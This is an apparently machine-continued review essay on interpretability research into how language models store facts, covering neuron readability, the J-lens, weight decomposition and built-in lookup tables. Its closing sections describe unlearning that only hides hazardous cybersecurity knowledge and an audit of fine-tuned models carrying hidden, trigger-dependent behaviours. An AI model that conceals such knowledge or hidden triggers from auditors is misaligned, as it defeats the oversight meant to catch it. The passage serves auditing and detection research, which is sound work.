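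Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. To study interference weights, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each weight by the size of its effect and by whether the effect helped. Anthropic had already found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Listing a model's facts from such weights could turn up a strong link between an athlete and a sport even though the model never uses that link.

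### The return to neurons

Cammarata argues that neurons are mostly readable on their own, and that the field adopted dictionaries because it misread a few early examples. The essay's first evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated things.

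For language, Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Each neuron counts as two cases, one for positive activations and one for negative. Many odd combinations make sense given the neuron's history. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

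Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Cammarata's and Hilton's positions are compatible, since someone can label a neuron without knowing what makes it fire.

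This matters particularly for facts. If a neuron fires mainly for basketball players, labelling it "basketball players" gives the result of the lookup but doesn't explain how the neuron recognises them. Different cars look alike, so a network short of space can use a broader category for its car neurons. It can't group players' names in this way until it has done the lookup.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero at each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages where the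 neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's real activations with simulated ones undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that the test allowed.

Results were best where neurons fired most strongly. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though there were exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally responded to tornadoes.

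Average loss is a poor measure of factual recall, though. Suppose one token in 200 depends on a rare fact, and the cut raises the loss on those tokens from 0.2 to 2.2, so the model can hardly recall those facts. If the average loss was 2 before the cut, this would raise it by only 2/200 = 0.01, or 0.5%, well within the 2.9% rise that the cut caused. The weak activations might therefore hold a lot of facts. Many small contributions can add up to a reliable answer, so it would be worth repeating the cut on questions about little-known people.

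Sparse use of neurons can still involve a very large number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each token to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for a person to follow even if every neuron had a perfect label. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-network models. In Goodfire's own test model, the original rule kept about 8% of neurons, or about 18% when an expert that is always on was counted.

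### Which of this work tested facts?

Goodfire's headline figures concern what makes neurons fire in general text. Shone and Dunlap tested facts directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and focused on what neurons add to the output. They studied this with the J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text, which gives one linear map per layer from an internal vector to the words it makes more likely. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes the average effect of passing through later layers. But it can be noisy. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions corrupt the average, and that grouping similar activations and discarding the worst groups gives better readings.

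Through this lens, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to other layers. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel is in layer 28 of 32, and an automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention John.

According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, removing 15 of the 18 facts required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons, or 0.01% to 0.06% of the model's total of about 460,000. After the researchers changed the neurons that support Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. It had apparently kept the information that the answer was a famous Latin American writer.

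This is good evidence that a person can read much of what happens when a model produces a fact, but weaker evidence that a person can read the lookup. Another team found that Llama 3.1 8B usually has an attribute available at the name by about layer 5, so a neuron in layer 28 is helping to state an answer the model already has. Google DeepMind's argument also implies that some neurons would represent "Latin American writer" once part of the answer is available. To test the lookup, someone would have to repeat the analysis on the first few layers at the last token of the name, and explain why the selected neurons fire for García Márquez and not for another Gabriel.

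### What a neuron reads and what it writes

The question of why a neuron fires concerns its input weights, while the J-lens describes its output weights. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, examined how training matches the two. For each neuron, they calculated

m = u · v

where v is the vector of output weights and u is the average direction in the residual stream that makes the neuron fire more strongly. A negative result means that the neuron writes against the direction it responds to. If both vectors have length 1 and m is −0.5, for example, an activation of 2 reduces the stream's component along u by 1.

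At the start of training, about half of the neurons have a negative m, as expected from random weights. In the largest of the three models the researchers trained, which has 405 million parameters, the share was 83.2% by the end of training, and 98.5% among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer. The pattern did not form when they trained on the same tokens in a shuffled order. When they reassigned the output vectors to different neurons and continued training, each vector gradually adapted to its new neuron's input weights.

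One possible reason is that a neuron removes part of a pattern from the residual stream after responding to it, so that later layers don't respond to it again. For a name, this would mean converting some of "Michael" plus "Jordan" into facts about the player. This is speculation, and Pythia's baseball neuron instead strengthens the direction it responds to.

A second finding was that most neurons affected the output through neurons in later layers, and only a few, mostly near the end of the model, noticeably changed the scores of words. Listing the words that a neuron promotes may therefore be of little help in understanding an early neuron involved in lookup, because its main effect could be a small change in what another neuron receives.

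### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid the gap between a network and its replacement by splitting up the original weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition, and an extra term holds whatever the pieces don't reproduce. Training aims to minimise the number of pieces the network needs on any given input. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. To enforce this, the method searches for the removals that change the output most and trains against them.

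Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the resulting pieces were interpretable, and they used them to trace how the model chooses a possessive pronoun and closes brackets. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. All of these tasks follow rules, so they don't show what VPD would find in a lookup table.

In principle, VPD suits a lookup well, because a linear associative memory is already a sum of the kind of pieces VPD looks for, with one piece per fact. Only the Michael Jordan piece is needed when the input is his name. VPD might then recover the list of facts from the weights, but the list would be long. In a matrix of Pythia's size, each piece has about 12,800 numbers, so a million facts would need 12.8 billion numbers, over four times the parameter count of the whole model. VPD also depends on the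 network using only some of its parts on each input. In the designed storage layers with random input weights, every neuron takes part in every fact, so only the output weights would split up neatly.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons, so the first results do not look like one piece per fact. Linsefors, who worked on both VPD and the hand-coding challenge, takes the low count as one reason to doubt that neurons use superposition in models near full capacity. Another reason is that superposition in both the neurons and the residual stream would cause too much interference.

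If this is right, a model that knows more facts than it has neurons must combine neurons that have broader meanings, much as 64 athletes can each have a different pattern over 12 neurons. But VPD could also hide rare facts because it is designed to use few pieces. A piece that the network needs once in a million tokens barely affects the training objective, so the method could merge it with others or leave it in the extra term. Running VPD on a network with a known list of random facts would show which explanation is correct.

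### Building the table into the model

Instead of searching for the table in a finished model, developers can build a model that has one. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, did this at Apple by changing what the feed-forward layers receive. In an ordinary transformer, their input is the residual stream, which depends on all the preceding text. In MemoryLLM it is always the current token's original embedding, x₀:

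x_new = x_old + attention(x_old) + m(x₀)

The vocabulary is finite, so the list of possible inputs is too. After training, the developers can run each feed-forward layer once for every token, store all its possible outputs in a table, and discard the layer.

Jaiswal and colleagues trained versions with 250 million to one billion parameters. They grouped the largest version's 128,000 tokens by the neurons each one activates and found recognisable clusters, such as punctuation, personal names and places. Reducing the feed-forward contribution did more harm to tasks that depend on stored knowledge than to tasks that depend on reasoning, so the table does hold facts.

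In this design, the feed-forward layers can't compute the AND of two name tokens, the operation that most of the research on athletes' names was about. They receive "Jordan" without "Michael", so they add the same vector for Michael Jordan as for the country. If the model can distinguish the athlete from other Jordans, attention must make the distinction. Attention is non-linear and can also store facts, so the least readable part of the lookup may have moved there.

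MemoryLLM also predicts text less well than an ordinary transformer. The researchers therefore offer a compromise, Flex-MemoryLLM, in which some feed-forward parameters receive the residual stream as usual. This closes most of the gap but brings back layers with no finite list of inputs. An explicit table can also be large, with about 6 billion entries for 128,000 tokens, 24 layers and, say, 2,000 dimensions.

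DeepSeek's Engram module, published in January 2026, comes closer to a table of names. It looks up short sequences of tokens, so "Michael Jordan" can have its own entry. A hash function assigns each sequence to rows of a fixed table, and a gate uses the context to determine how much of the stored vector to use. Different sequences can share a row, so its contents may be a compromise between unrelated names. Engram's lookup is easy to inspect, but the model keeps its ordinary layers, so a fact stored in the table may also be stored in those layers.

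### Leaving the lookup closed

Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may not be necessary to read the lookup for facts. They recommend treating the early layers as a closed component that turns names into multi-token embeddings, much like the ordinary embedding matrix, and studying how later layers use the result.

An obvious objection is that a whole language model also maps text to outputs, and calling it a lookup table explains nothing. The team reply that there are far fewer known names than possible texts. They also expect the most important computations, including those relevant to safety, to happen in the middle and later layers. Those layers might be understandable given a dictionary of simpler representations, regardless of how those representations were produced. The team still regard their lack of progress as meaningful evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole model.

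About a year later, Nanda similarly concluded that the project's attempt to understand facts in superposition had been a good idea at the outset but had produced fairly negative results, and that researchers should pursue other approaches such as transcoders. Nanda still considered the circuit analysis among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, but thought the project had taken much too long and that few people had built on it.

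Lawrence Chan, another interpretability researcher, pointed out a limit of those other approaches. It isn't clear what even a very large sparse autoencoder would find for a memorised canary string, which has no internal structure. Chan saw such memorisation as a major reason for pessimism about explaining models completely, but hoped that no interesting reasoning depends heavily on it. If so, researchers might still be able to recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they couldn't list every fact.

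The argument for reading the component is that nobody can otherwise check everything it stores. Tests only cover the names and phrases someone thinks to try. Pietro Mennea's name is four tokens long in GPT-2, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Running them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years. The set of known names is small, but testing only those would miss any hidden entry that isn't a known name.

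Recent work on unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, shows how a test of behaviour can mislead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. 新智元 reports that some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when choosing a letter from A to D. It also reports that when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right one first for most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

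With two of the methods, removing a single direction from the models' internal vectors raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The researchers found this by studying what the models did with their knowledge after retrieving it, without explaining how any fact was stored. This rather supports Google DeepMind's advice.

Their audit of fine-tuned models supports the same conclusion. An AI auditor examined 58 models with hidden behaviours. One model would discuss Israeli food only once the year was 2027, but none of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared. Seeing only the models' outputs, the auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of its attempts. A method that exaggerated the changes from fine-tuning raised this to 61%, and adding information about individual neurons raised it to 75%. With that information, the auditor identified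 the Israeli food behaviour in all three attempts.

These auditors could compare each model with the version from before the fine-tuning, which many real auditors couldn't do. If a model picks up an unwanted association during its original training, there's no clean version to compare it with. Defenders of the closed component could reply that a stored item can do nothing until the model retrieves it, and that it must then appear in the residual stream, where a monitor can look for it. This is a strong reply for a model in use, if the monitor has a probe or feature for the item, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide before release whether the model contains such an item.

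For that purpose, an auditor only needs a way to find the keys, the inputs for which the component has something stored. Explaining every weight would be excessive, and a table of a million labelled rows might be too long to check. Tigges and colleagues have produced text that makes individual neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The early layers of Pythia also write longer vectors for familiar names. A search for token sequences that produce unusually long output vectors could therefore find stored items that nobody had thought to test, even if the lookup remained unexplained.
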